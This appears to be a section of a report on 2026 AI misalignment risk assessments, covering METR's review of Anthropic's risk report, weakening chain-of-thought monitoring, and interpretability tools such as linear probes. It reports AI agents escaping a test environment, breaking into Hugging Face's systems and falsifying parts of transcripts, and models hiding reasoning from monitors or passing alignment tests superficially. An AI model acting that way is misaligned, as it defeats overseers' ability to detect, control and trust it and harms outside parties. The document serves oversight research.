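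METR published its own assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

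The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' agreement is little evidence that inspection has shown the models to be safe. If limited capability is the main reason to expect low risk, the case for low risk will weaken as models improve, even if every future audit finds nothing.

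Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment tests. Such a model could pass without recognising that it was being tested.

### Will inspecting internals become more necessary?

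In February, Anthropic could still argue that any complicated plan would have to appear in a model's written reasoning. A model may leave things out of that text, but it can reason about them only to a limited extent, because it has to write out long chains of steps. In one check, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding useful information in the exact wording.

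That argument has become weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error let the reward depend on the model's private reasoning in 8% of episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

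Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. Its main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey describes a shift to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including white-box monitoring and investigating why models have misbehaved.

The investigation of an OpenAI incident in July 2026 shows why such work may be needed. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. Neither their report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability.

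The same case also supports using simpler measures. OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. Investigators could have learned more from the model's activations, but existing tools are poorly suited to long agent runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that most current techniques struggle with complex environments and long written reasoning.

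In his talk, Nanda criticises the field's old ambition to reverse-engineer a model completely and "say for sure there's no deception there". He doubts that internal inspection will ever provide that assurance. His team judges methods by whether they help with a measurable task on current models. It found sparse autoencoders useful for suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than linear probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and simple steering when the researchers already knew what concept they wanted to detect or change. According to course notes from the MIT group MAIA, he believes interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several defences.

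The two positions are compatible, because Lindsey's argument that white-box methods are becoming more necessary doesn't mean they are reliable enough to show that a model is safe. Nanda's colleagues share the concern about written reasoning and expect future models to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would make today's monitoring of text useless. They suggest looking for ways to translate that reasoning back into language.

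They also recommend linear probes as a first layer of monitoring, because probes reuse the model's own computations and so take little extra compute. A probe could check every conversation in real use, but a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. The team therefore proposes sending suspicious cases to investigator agents, which would use edited prompts and interpretability tools to find out what caused each one.
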